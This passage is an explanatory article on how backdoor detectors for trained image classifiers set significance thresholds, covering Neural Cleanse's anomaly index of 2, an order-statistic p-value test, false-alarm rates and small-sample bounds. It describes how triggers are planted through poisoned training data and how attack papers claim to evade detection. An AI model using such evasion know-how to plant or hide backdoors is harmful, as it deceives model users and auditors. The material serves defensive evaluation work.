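# Setting detection thresholds when screening trained models for backdoors

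## What a backdoor screen decides and what a significance level promises

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model, either during training or by editing the finished model, and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The usual example is BadNets, which introduced such attacks on image classifiers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe its models as performing well on test data until a simple visual trigger caused an error, such as a wrong label for a stop sign. The attacker adds pictures that contain the trigger to the training data and falsely labels them as belonging to a chosen class, called the target class. The trained classifier then assigns inputs that contain the trigger to that class.

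Testing a classifier on normal images does not reveal a backdoor. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) trained image classifiers with backdoors that worked on more than 97% of triggered images on average. Those classifiers still labelled about 91.2% of normal test images correctly, compared with 91.5% for classifiers without a backdoor.

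People who download a finished model have to judge it without having seen how it was made. Xiang and colleagues consider users of phone apps and owners of old systems whose training data are lost. These people can run the model and may have a few correctly labelled images, but they cannot search the training set for poisoned examples. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) assumes they have even less, with no images and no other models known to be clean for comparison. Reese and colleagues add the case of an attacker who takes an open model from Hugging Face, plants a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name.

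Model-level screening means deciding whether a whole trained model contains a backdoor. It differs from checking each input for a trigger while the model is in use, and it is a smaller task than finding out what the trigger is. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) assigns the question "Is there a backdoor at all?" to an auditor with many saved models to check.

### The test and its two errors

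A screen can test the null hypothesis that a model is clean, meaning that nobody planted a backdoor in it. The detector computes a detection statistic, a number that measures suspicion, from the model or from each of its classes. Xiang and colleagues, for instance, look for the smallest change to the images of one class that makes the classifier assign most of them to another class. A backdoor can make a small change enough, so an unusually small one is suspicious. They use the reciprocal of the change's size as the statistic, so that higher numbers mean more suspicion.

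The null distribution is the distribution this statistic would have if there were no backdoor. The p-value is the probability, under the null distribution, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. The screen flags the model if the p-value falls below a significance level, written θ or α.

A p-value of 0.03 therefore means that 3% of clean models would look at least this suspicious. It does not mean that the model has a 3% chance of being clean, because that chance also depends on how rare backdoors are among the models under test. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* describes this misreading as severe and widespread. A high p-value means that a clean model could easily have produced the statistic, but it does not rule out a backdoor, because a well-hidden one could produce the same statistic.

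The screen can flag a clean model, which the user then discards or puts through a repair that reduces its accuracy, or it can pass a backdoored model, which then goes into use. The false detection rate is the share of clean models that the screen flags, and the true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major issue throughout TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Some of the clean models were bad at recognising one class. Others had learned accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Flagging a model with such a shortcut still counts as a false alarm under the definition used here, even if the warning is useful to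 the model's owner.

A conservative cutoff flags fewer models than a liberal one. On the p-value scale, a smaller θ is more conservative. Xiang and colleagues use 0.05 by default and also try 0.01 as a conservative level and 0.2 as a liberal one. On a scale of raw scores, where high means suspicious, a higher cutoff is more conservative. Lowering the cutoff therefore has opposite effects on the two scales, which matters when comparing detectors that report p-values with detectors that report raw scores.

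### Why a level of 0.05 should flag 5% of clean models

Let T be the statistic of a randomly chosen clean model, and let F(t) be the probability that T is at most t. A model that scores t gets the p-value 1 − F(t). A clean model's p-value is at most θ when F(T) is at least 1 − θ, which means that T is in the top θ share of its distribution. This happens with probability θ for any θ between 0 and 1 and any continuous F, so the p-values of clean models are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

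If we rank a thousand clean models from most to least suspicious, the fiftieth has a p-value of about 0.05 and the five-hundredth about 0.5, so a cutoff at 0.05 flags the top fifty, or 5%. On this basis Xiang and colleagues write that θ = 0.05 "should induce 5% false detections". The actual rate equals this nominal rate if the null distribution is correct and the p-value belongs to the whole model rather than to one class picked out of many.

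A defender without clean models cannot observe the correct null distribution. The usual substitute is a curve fitted to the less suspicious classes of the model under inspection. For a classifier with ten classes, Wang and colleagues have nine numbers to fit, and they concede that the theoretical false detection rate may be off for this reason. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that a p-value depends on every assumption used to compute it, so a small one can result from a backdoor or from a badly fitted curve. If the fitted curve's upper tail is too thin, p-values come out too small and the screen flags more than 5% of clean models. If the tail is too heavy, p-values come out too large, and the screen flags fewer than 5% of clean models but misses more backdoors.

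Anyone who does have clean models can also use uniformity as a check, by computing the models' p-values and seeing whether they are evenly spread. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* discusses using the same idea to spot faulty randomisation in medicine. Xiang and colleagues found a mean p-value of 0.590 across 25 clean classifiers, compared with 0.5 for a uniform distribution. Their p-values tended to be high, which makes for fewer false alarms than the nominal rate.

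### Testing the most suspicious class

Most detectors for classifiers compute one statistic per class, or one per pair of classes, and judge the model by the largest. Suppose that each class of a clean model crosses the cutoff by chance with probability a. If the classes are independent, all K of them stay below the cutoff with probability (1 − a)^K, so at least one crosses it with probability 1 − (1 − a)^K. The table gives this probability for ten classes, for the 90 ordered pairs that ten classes form, and for one hundred classes.

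| Statistics per model | Clean models flagged if a = 0.05 | Clean models flagged if a = 0.01 | Value of a that gives 5% per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9.6% | 0.51% |
| 90 | 99% | 60% | 0.057% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 0.051% |

A screen that applied a 0.05 level to each class separately would flag about 40% of clean models with ten classes, and nearly every clean model with a hundred. Computing the p-value of the largest statistic corrects for this. If G(r) is the probability, under the null, that a single statistic is at most r, then the largest of m independent statistics is at most r with probability G(r)^m. The p-value for the whole model is therefore 1 − G(r_max)^m, where r_max is the largest statistic observed. Xiang and colleagues use this formula with m = K(K − 1), the number of ordered pairs of classes in a model with K classes. If the most suspicious of 90 pairs has a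 p-value of 0.001 on its own, the model's p-value is 1 − 0.999^90, or about 0.086, so a screen at the 0.05 level does not flag the model.

Wang and colleagues compute one statistic for each of K classes and use the exponent K − 1, although the exponent for K independent statistics would be K. With ten classes and a correct null distribution, this raises the false detection rate slightly, from 5% to about 5.5%.

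The test also assumes that the class statistics are independent, which is doubtful because they all come from one network and similar classes are likely to give similar values. Wrongly assuming independence does little to raise the false alarm rate. Whatever the dependence, the chance that at least one of K classes crosses the cutoff is at most K times a, or 5.1% for ten classes at 0.51% each. If the statistics rise and fall together, the true chance is lower and the test is conservative.

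An error in the null matters more, and correcting for the number of classes magnifies it. Suppose the statistics follow a normal curve, and a detector's null has a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 1.2. For a single statistic, the 5% cutoff is 1.645, and clean models exceed it 8.5% of the time. For the largest of ten statistics, one per class, the cutoff is about 2.57. Each class then exceeds it 1.6% of the time instead of 0.51%, and the screen flags about 15% of clean models, three times the nominal rate. Adding classes moves the cutoff further into the tail, where a curve fitted to a handful of ordinary values is least reliable.

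### Curves that leave the cutoff open

Many papers avoid choosing a cutoff by reporting results for all cutoffs at once. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves from strictest to most lenient. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than guessing.

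TrojAI adopted the AUC for practical reasons. Its leaderboard at first used cross entropy, which compares a detector's probability of a backdoor with the truth and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Research teams spent much effort adjusting their probabilities, and learned to clip them away from 0 and 1, although their yes-or-no verdicts were often already right. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the AUC measures how well a detector separates clean from poisoned models, while cross entropy also captures calibration and is the harder test.

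The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it gives no information about where to set the cutoff. Adding ten to every score leaves the AUC unchanged but changes which models a fixed cutoff flags. Detectors with the same AUC can also perform very differently at the cutoffs a user would consider. A detector that ranks 80% of backdoored models above every clean model and the other 20% below every clean model has an AUC of 0.8, and it can catch 80% of backdoored models without a false alarm. A detector that ranks 20% of clean models above every backdoored model and the other 80% below every backdoored model also has an AUC of 0.8, but it catches nothing until it has flagged a fifth of all clean models. A user who can tolerate 5% false alarms could use the first detector but not the second.

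A partial AUC, which covers only low false detection rates, narrows the gap. Wang and colleagues report a partial AUC of 0.2470, out of a possible 0.25, for false detection rates up to 0.25 in an experiment where every class was a target class. The full curve helps more, but only if its points are labelled with their cutoffs, a condition that *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* sets for medical tests. An unlabelled curve shows that a good cutoff exists for the models in the experiment, but not what it is.

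### How much a small count of clean models can establish

Users need to know the false detection rate at a stated cutoff, which researchers estimate by running the detector on models they know to be clean. Training models is expensive, so researchers test only a small number. At θ = 0.05, Xiang and colleagues flagged none of 25 clean classifiers, and Wang and colleagues flagged none of 30 on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset. Both observed rates are zero, but the true rates could be higher.

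Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bounds show how high a detector's false detection rate could be, given its results on clean models. Suppose a detector flags k of n clean models. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the false detection rate q at which the probability of k or fewer false alarms would be 5%. At any higher rate, so few false alarms would be even less likely. The method uses the binomial distribution directly because the normal approximation fails here. With no false alarms, the approximation gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that testing 25 models is enough to know the rate exactly.

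For k = 0, the chance that the screen flags none of n independent clean models is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

- For 25 models, 0.05^(1/25) = 0.887, so the upper bound is about 11%.
- For 30 models, 0.05^(1/30) = 0.905, so the upper bound is about 9.5%.

A single false alarm among the 25 would have raised the bound to about 18%. With no false alarms in 25, a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, has an upper end of about 14%, so it matters whether a paper reports a one-sided or a two-sided limit.

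Finding no false alarms in 25 clean models is thus compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 10%, twice the nominal 5%. It is also compatible with the nominal rate, since a detector that flags exactly 5% of clean models has a 28% chance (0.95^25) of flagging none in 25. The 11% upper bound also assumes that the test models are a fair sample of the clean models the user will meet. Xiang and colleagues' 25 classifiers shared an architecture, training set and training procedure, so the bound applies to models made that way. Even for models this uniform, it takes 59 clean models without a false alarm to bring the upper bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

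## The anomaly index of 2 in Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector for image classifiers, flags a model if its anomaly index exceeds 2. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) attached 95% confidence to this cutoff. That figure applies to one class of a model rather than the whole model, and in later experiments the detector flagged from 0% to 70% of clean models. Designers of new attacks still test against the cutoff of 2.

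### From patches to an index

Neural Cleanse looks for the shortcut that a backdoor creates into the target class. It treats each class in turn as a possible target and searches for the smallest patch that sends images of the other classes there. The patch consists of a colour pattern and a mask. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0, which leaves the original pixel alone, and 1, which replaces it with the pattern. The search minimises the sum of two terms:

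classification loss for the chosen class + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The search adjusts the weight λ as it runs so that the patch works on more than 99% of images. The patch's size is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels it covers. In a handwritten-digit classifier with a 16-pixel trigger, the search recovered a patch of size 12.

The detector then checks whether one patch is much smaller than the rest. It takes the median size and measures how far each size lies from it. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is

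|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Suppose that the patches for a ten-class model have sizes 22, 58, 63, 67, 70, 74, 77, 81, 88 and 95.

- The median lies halfway between 70 and 74, at 72.
- The distances from 72, in ascending order, are 2, 2, 5, 5, 9, 9, 14, 16, 23 and 50, so the MAD is 9.
- The denominator is 1.4826 × 9 = 13.34.
- The smallest patch has an index of 50 / 13.34 = 3.75, and the detector flags the model.

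The largest patch has an index of 1.72. Even an index above 2 would not count, because only small patches suggest a backdoor. The MAD is useful here because one extreme value barely affects it. With the mean and ordinary standard deviation, the patch of size 22 would score only 2.4, because it inflates the standard deviation.

### What the 95% refers to

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median. The MAD is therefore 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1.4826 (1/0.6745) gives the standard deviation. An index of 2 means that a value is two standard deviations from the median, and about 95% of a normal distribution lies closer than that.

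Wang, Yao and colleagues conclude that a data point with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This reverses the conditional probability, as in the common misreading of p-values. The normal distribution implies only that an ordinary class has less than a 5% chance of an index above 2.

Neural Cleanse then applies the same reasoning to whole models. All six of its backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, which it interprets as a more than 99.7% probability that each was infected. Later papers repeated this step. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) takes an index above 2 to mean a backdoor "with 95% confidence", and *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) calls any such model more than 95% likely to be backdoored.

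A model receives the index of its most suspicious class, so its false detection rate grows with the number of classes. If patch sizes are normal, 2.3% of ordinary classes fall more than two standard deviations below the centre. If they are also independent, the detector flags a share 1 − 0.97725^K of clean models with K classes:

- 21% for 10 classes
- 63% for 43 classes
- 90% for 100 classes

Under the same assumptions, keeping the rate at 5% per model would require a cutoff of about 3.04 for 43 classes and 3.28 for 100.

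One of the original backdoored models, a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, had an index of 3.91. A single ordinary class chosen in advance would have an index that high about once in 20,000 cases. The chance that at least one of 1,283 ordinary classes reaches it is about 6%, so on this calculation a test at the 0.05 level would narrowly fail to flag the model.

### False alarms on clean models

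Wang, Yao and colleagues reported no clean model with an anomaly index above 2, but they tested only five different clean models, and no false alarms in five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. In the backdoored face recogniser, the detector flagged 23 uninfected classes as well as the real target, while a normal distribution predicts about 29. Wang, Yao and colleagues considered this harmless because those classes were easier to attack and their repair method would fix them too. That reasoning holds for a model that already has a backdoor, but in a clean model a single such class is enough to cause a false alarm.

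Xiang and colleagues ran four variants of Neural Cleanse on their 25 clean CIFAR-10 models, which sort images into ten classes. The standard version flagged 16%. Measuring patches by the L2 norm instead of L1 raised this to 28%, and lowering λ from 1.5 to 1.0 gave 24%. A version whose patches had to work on only 50% of images, instead of 80%, flagged 4%. The first three rates are close enough to 21% for chance to explain the gaps. The differences between variants also mean that "an index of 2" defines a test only once the search settings are fixed.

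Wang, Xiang and colleagues later found higher rates on CIFAR-10 in a comparison for the detector MM-BD, and also tested three other datasets. The last column of the table gives the rate that the normal calculation predicts for an index of 2.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean models | Flagged | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 30 | 43% | 21% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 30 | 33% | 63% |
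| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30 | 47% | 90% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 10 | 70% | 99% |

These rates may not come from a cutoff of exactly 2, because the experimenters chose the threshold that gave each rival method its best performance. If they balanced false alarms against missed backdoors, the cutoff they chose could have been above or below 2.

Two other groups did use a threshold of 2. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, found that Neural Cleanse flagged 6 of 10 clean traffic-sign classifiers built on MobileNet, a compact network for phones. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of four large architectures and two datasets. Neural Cleanse flagged two of the eight clean models and three of the eight backdoored ones. For two of those three, the clean model with the same architecture and dataset was also flagged.

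### Why the calculation and the measurements differ

Sampling error cannot explain the gaps between the measured and predicted rates in the table. The measured rate is twice the prediction with ten classes and well below the prediction with more.

Ten classes provide very few values for estimating the spread. If the 22 in the example above were 46, as might happen in a clean model, the MAD would still be 9, the index would be 1.95, and the model would pass. If the patch of size 63 then grew to 64 and the one of size 81 shrank to 80, the MAD would fall to 8 and the index would rise to 2.19. The detector would flag the model even though its smallest patch had not changed. An estimate of spread from ten values is often too small, which tends to produce extra false alarms. With two classes the method does not work at all, because the index is always 0.67.

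Patch sizes are also not normally distributed. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the sizes are non-negative and asymmetric, and cite work that supports using the MAD on such data. But the 95% figure assumes a normal distribution, even when the MAD is used to measure spread. Because no patch can be smaller than zero, the index of a small patch cannot exceed median / (1.4826 × MAD). If the MAD is more than about 34% of the median, no small patch can reach an index of 2. In the clean 1,283-class face recogniser, no class with a small patch had an index above 2, whereas a normal distribution would predict about 29. A short lower tail could explain why models with many classes raise fewer alarms than predicted.

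Some clean classes naturally have unusually small patches. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a patch for CIFAR-10 that looks like an aeroplane and makes the classifier output "airplane". Nobody planted this patch, but the search returns it just as it would return a planted trigger.

The search can also fail. For some classes, Xiang and colleagues could not find any patch that moved enough images, and the search stopped at a preset maximum size. They discarded those sizes to avoid distorting the median, which left even fewer for the estimate. *Pick your Poison* reports that the search can also get stuck at a poor solution and miss the simple patch triggers it was designed to find. The number of images available may matter as well. Xiang and colleagues used 100 per class, while Wang, Xiang and colleagues used ten on CIFAR-10 and one on the other datasets.

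### Why a lower cutoff did not help

Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger works on images of every class except the target. An attacker can instead poison images of a single source class, such as cars, so that the trigger only needs to work on that class. The backdoor then provides no reliable shortcut from the other classes to the target, so a patch that makes the model classify images of every class as the target may be as large as it would be without the backdoor.

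Xiang and colleagues tested this with a faint chessboard pattern across the whole image. When the attack used all nine other classes as sources, the standard version of Neural Cleanse identified the target in all 25 models. When it used one source class, the detector succeeded in 4 of 25 and also flagged 4 clean models. A lower cutoff would catch more of the single-source attacks, but the highest indices of the backdoored and clean models overlapped so much that no cutoff separated them. The L2 variant found 64% of the single-source attacks but also flagged 28% of clean models.

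The detection rate depends on the trigger. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 43% false alarms, Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse caught 28 of 30 single-source attacks that used a small patch of random noise, but only 11 of 30 in which the patch was partly transparent.

Tian and colleagues had a different problem with their MobileNet traffic-sign models. The index ranked the models reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.84 for ordinary backdoors, but a cutoff of 2 flagged 60% of the clean ones. They called the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and instead reported the AUC and the detection rate at a cutoff that flagged at most 10% of clean models. With ten clean models, that limit allows one false alarm, so it is also a rough estimate.

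Their own attack plants a backdoor that becomes active only after someone compresses the model to save memory. Before compression, some of these models had lower indices than ordinary clean models, with an AUC as low as 0. They suspected that training a model for compression lowers its index whether or not it has a backdoor, and clean models trained in the same way did score much lower than ordinary clean ones. A cutoff that suits one way of training may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same dataset and architecture.

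### An index below 2 as proof of stealth

Papers that propose new attacks often run Neural Cleanse on a backdoored model and present an index below 2 as evidence that the attack is stealthy. *BadEncoder* (2021) reported indices consistently below 2 and concluded that the detector could not find its backdoors. *BadBone* (2026) tested six backdoored models, gave an index of 1.03 as an example, and concluded that Neural Cleanse fails against the attack. *Checkerboard* (2026) reported indices of 0.96 and 1.12 for two models, "well below the standard detection threshold of 2".

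Such a result shows that the detector missed these particular models at this cutoff. Two misses out of two are compatible with a detection rate of up to 78%, and even six out of six would be compatible with a rate of up to 39%. A miss also doesn't show that the attack's design was responsible. Qiu and colleagues used small, fixed triggers of the kind Neural Cleanse was built to find, made no attempt to hide them, and still got an index below 2 for five of eight backdoored models.

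The spread of the attack's pattern cannot fully explain the low indices in *Checkerboard*. The paper attributes them to Neural Cleanse's search, which favours small, localised patches, whereas the attack spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. But Neural Cleanse found the equally widespread chessboard pattern of Xiang and colleagues in every model when the attack used all the other classes as sources.

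A backdoored model can also pass at 2 and still have a higher index than a clean one. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) measured indices of 0.81 and 1.65 for its two attacks on CIFAR-10, against 1.32 for a clean model. In *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024), the backdoored CIFAR-10 model also had a higher index than the clean one. Both papers treated an index below 2 as sufficient evidence of stealth. One clean model per comparison is too few to tell whether a lower cutoff would have worked, but the possibility undermines that claim.

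An index above 2 also needs checking. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports an index of 3.052 in a backdoored ImageNet classifier, but for "pencil sharpener", which was not the target class. If patch sizes were normally distributed and the search covered all thousand ImageNet classes, about 74% of clean models would have at least one class with an index above 3.

Some papers from 2026 use better controls. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors deliberately made to work less often, and compares them with clean models and conventional backdoors. Neural Cleanse found the target class of the conventional backdoor but not that of the weakened one, so the miss was not simply due to a broken set-up. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) addresses a fault in the index, which becomes unstable when all patches are about the same size and the MAD is close to zero. It sets a minimum MAD of 5% of the median and reports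 the highest index over all classes, because a real defender does not know which class is the target.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) tested a backdoor that stays dormant until a user trains the model further on clean data. Neural Cleanse flagged none of 10 clean models, none of 5 with the dormant backdoor and 1 of 5 after further training. In that one model, the true target was not among the five most suspicious classes, so the alarm may have been chance. The dataset has 45 classes, so assuming normally distributed indices, almost two thirds of clean models should trigger an alarm. None of the 10 did, which puts the false alarm rate below about 26% at 95% confidence. A cutoff of 2 was therefore much stricter for these models than the calculation suggests, and a lower one might have caught more backdoors without many false alarms. Testing that would require comparing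 the indices of the clean and backdoored models, not just counting how many exceed 2.

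## The order-statistic test and its default level of 0.05

Neural Cleanse's false detection rate depends on how many classes a model has. Xiang and colleagues avoid this by computing a single p-value for the whole model. They write that the test's significance level θ, 0.05 by default, "can in principle be set to fix the false detection rate". Changing θ to 0.01 or 0.2 made little difference on their own test models, but later tests found more false alarms.

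### One perturbation for each pair of classes

For each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in a ten-class model, the detector searches for a small change to the pixels that makes the model classify images of the first class as the second. The search starts from no change, moves in the direction that raises the average probability of the second class, and stops once the model assigns at least 80% of the images to that class.

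In 25 models with a chessboard trigger, the search found a change with an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) of about 0.10 for the attacked pair. The average for pairs without a backdoor was 1.24. The trigger in these models had a norm of 1.2, so the search found a much fainter version of the same pattern that still worked.

The reciprocals used as the detection statistic are therefore about 10 for the attacked pair and 0.8 for a typical other pair. Without the reciprocal, the suspicious values would cluster just above zero, where it is hard to separate them from ordinary ones with a curve.

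### Fitting the null distribution

The detector estimates the null distribution from the same 90 numbers that it tests, and if the model has a backdoor, the backdoor affects some of them. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attack has only one target class, so with K classes, at most K − 1 pairs can belong to the attack, one for each class other than the target. The detector leaves out the K − 1 largest values and fits the null distribution to the remaining (K − 1)², or 81 of the 90 for a model with ten classes.

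Leaving out only the largest value would not be enough, even for an attack with one source class. When the attack trained a model to label triggered automobiles as trucks, the trigger often made the model label images of other classes as trucks too, so several pairs with truck as the target had unusually large values.

In a clean model, however, the nine largest values are ordinary ones, and without them the sample has no upper tail. The detector corrects for this by conditioning. Let r_min be the smallest of the omitted values, g the density of a Gamma distribution and G its cumulative distribution function. Given that a value lies below r_min, its density is

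g(r) / G(r_min)

The detector fits the Gamma parameters by maximising the product of these conditional densities over the 81 remaining values. The same parameters define the full curve, including the part above r_min.

The exponential distribution, a special case of the Gamma, shows how much the conditioning matters. Suppose the 90 values of a clean model follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The 81 smallest lie below about 2.3 and have a mean of about 0.74. An ordinary exponential fit to them also has mean 0.74, so its tail is too thin and a test at 0.05 would flag about 29% of clean models. The conditional fit accounts for the missing values and recovers a mean close to 1.

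Fitting the curve to all 90 values causes the opposite error. If nine backdoor pairs each have a value of 10 and the other 81 values average 1, the overall mean is 1.9, which gives a p-value of 0.37, and the model passes. Leaving out the nine values lowers the fitted mean to about 1 and the p-value to 0.004.

Xiang and colleagues measured this second error. When they fitted the curve to all 90 values, the detection rates in their three groups of backdoored models fell from 92%, 92% and 100% to 48%, 44% and 52%. Neither method flagged any clean model. The fit to all 90 values also left out the conditioning, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of conditioning alone.

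Later detectors handle the omitted values differently. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) leaves out several values because an attack can produce more than one large value for the same target class. *L-RED* (2020), a faster detector with one statistic per class, leaves out only the largest and fits an ordinary Gamma curve to the rest. If ten class statistics followed an exponential distribution and the detector fitted an ordinary exponential curve to the nine smallest, a test at 0.05 would flag about 16% of clean models.

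### What each level requires

With this fitted curve, the model's p-value for its largest observed value, r_max, is

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1))

For ten classes, p is below θ when the tail probability of the largest value, 1 − G(r_max), is below 1 − (1 − θ)^(1/90). When θ = 0.05, this bound is 1 − 0.95^(1/90) = 0.00057. The last column of the table shows how large the largest value must be, as a multiple of the mean, if the null distribution is exponential.

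| θ | Tail probability must be below | Roughly one value in | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0025 | 400 | 6.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.00057 | 1,800 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.00011 | 9,000 | 9.1 |

Lowering the level twentyfold, from 0.2 to 0.01, raises the required value by only about half. A strong backdoor easily exceeds all three cutoffs. For example, a version of the detector that searches the network's internal features gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹³ for a model whose trigger multiplied pixel values in a chessboard pattern. The choice of level matters only for backdoors whose largest value falls in the narrow range between the cutoffs.

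All three cutoffs lie far beyond the data used for the fit. In a clean model, the 81 values come from the lower nine tenths of the distribution, while a value beyond the 0.05 cutoff occurs only once in about 1,800 cases. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Xiang and colleagues chose the Gamma distribution and note that their method would also work with other curves with one long tail, such as the exponential or inverse Gaussian. Two such curves can be nearly the same over the range of the 81 values and still give different p-values for the largest value.

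*No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on winning solutions in the Rayan AI Contest, describes an entry that tried every candidate distribution in the SciPy library on the classes' confidence scores. The entrants kept the exponential because it best separated clean from backdoored models, and they flagged any model with a p-value below 0.08. A distribution chosen this way may not describe clean models correctly, so the p-value is only a score, and there is no reason to expect a cutoff of 0.08 to produce 8% false alarms.

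### Dependence between pairs

The formula treats the 90 values as independent, but values for pairs that share a target class are especially likely to be similar. This positive dependence lowers the actual false detection rate below θ. If the values for the nine pairs in each target class always rose and fell together, the 90 pairs would behave like ten independent ones, and a test at level 0.05 would flag only 0.57% of clean models.

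This holds only if the fitted curve is right for every pair. Dependence also makes the fit less reliable, since 81 related values contain less information than 81 independent ones. Some pairs also follow a different distribution from the rest. If a classifier already mistakes many cats for dogs, a small change is enough to make it classify 80% of cats as dogs. When several such pairs share a target class, they are among the values omitted from the fit, so the curve reflects only the more difficult pairs. A clean model can then produce the same pattern as a backdoored one.

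Xiang and colleagues tested a correction for pairs of classes that the classifier already confuses. It tracks how the share of misclassified images grows with the size of the change made to them, fits a cubic curve, and estimates how large a change would account for the initial confusion. The detector adds this amount to the measured size, which makes the pair less suspicious. The correction cannot help when two classes are very similar but the classifier rarely confuses them, and Xiang and colleagues leave this case to future work.

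### Results at the default level

The main experiment used four groups of 25 ResNet-20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In one group, the trigger changed four pixels and automobiles were the only source class. Two groups had the faint chessboard trigger, one with automobiles as the only source class and the other with all nine non-target classes as sources. The fourth group was clean.

Five versions of the detector, which differed in how they searched for or measured the change, found 92% to 100% of the backdoored models in each group at θ = 0.05. None flagged a clean model, but there were only 25 clean models, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 11%.

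These figures understate how well the detector works as a screen, because a detection counted only if the detector also named a correct pair of source and target classes. In the group with the chessboard trigger and one source class, every version scored 92%, or 23 of 25. In the other two models, the detector raised an alarm and named the right target, but chose a different source class that the trigger also affected. It therefore detected the backdoor in all 25 models, and no change to θ would have altered the 92% score.

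Xiang and colleagues also varied the share of images that the change had to move to another class, between 40% and 90%. At θ = 0.05, detection of the four-pixel trigger fell as low as 80%, and they suggest raising θ to compensate. With ten images per class instead of 100, the detector still found more than 80% of models with this trigger.

### Levels of 0.01 and 0.2

To check whether the results depended on 0.05, Xiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a conservative level of 0.01 and a liberal one of 0.2. For the chessboard triggers, the detection rates did not change at all. They stayed at 92% with one source class and 100% with nine, for all five versions and all three levels. The differences were confined to the four-pixel trigger and the clean models:

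| Version of the detector | Four-pixel backdoors found at θ = 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.2 | Clean models flagged at θ = 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84% / 92% / 96% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Search uses only images not yet moved | 88% / 92% / 96% | 0% / 0% / 4% |
| Search uses only images classified correctly at the start | 88% / 96% / 96% | 0% / 0% / 4% |
| Correction for confused classes | 96% / 96% / 96% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
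| L1 norm instead of L2 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 8% |

Each model accounts for four percentage points. In the standard version, 21 of the 25 four-pixel models had p-values below 0.01 and a correctly named pair, two more had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and one had a p-value between 0.05 and 0.2. Raising the level from 0.01 to 0.2 therefore changed the verdict on three models. With the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), the same increase changed the verdict on two clean models and no backdoored ones.

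The liberal level, θ = 0.2, is the most informative about false alarms. At θ = 0.05, a correctly calibrated test has a 28% chance of flagging none of 25 clean models. At θ = 0.2 it should flag about five, and the chance of flagging none is 0.8^25, or 0.4%. The standard version flagged none, which is strong evidence that its true false-alarm rate at θ = 0.2 is below 20%. The L1 version flagged two. A correctly calibrated test would flag two or fewer about 10% of the time, so the evidence that this version is conservative is much weaker.

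Xiang and colleagues explain the low rate by the shape of the data. Clean models produce fewer values in the long upper tail than a Gamma curve predicts, so the p-values are too high. The mean p-value of 0.590 for clean models in the standard version also suggests this, but 25 uniform values would have a mean at least that high about 6% of the time. It is stronger evidence that no p-value was below 0.2. Values spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 would have a mean of 0.6, close to the observed mean.

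For these models, the standard version would have found one more backdoor at a level of 0.2 than at 0.05, still without flagging any clean models. A level of 0.2 also allows a fairer comparison with Neural Cleanse. Xiang and colleagues chose 0.05 partly to match that detector's 95% confidence, but for a ten-class model this confidence corresponds to a nominal false-positive rate of about 21%. The standard Neural Cleanse flagged 16% of the same clean models.

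### A backdoor that a level of 0.01 would miss

A related detector shows how a test with a strict level can miss an attack. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the test for a defender who holds the training data and suspects someone has poisoned it. The defender trains a classifier on the data and, as before, searches for a small change for each pair of classes.

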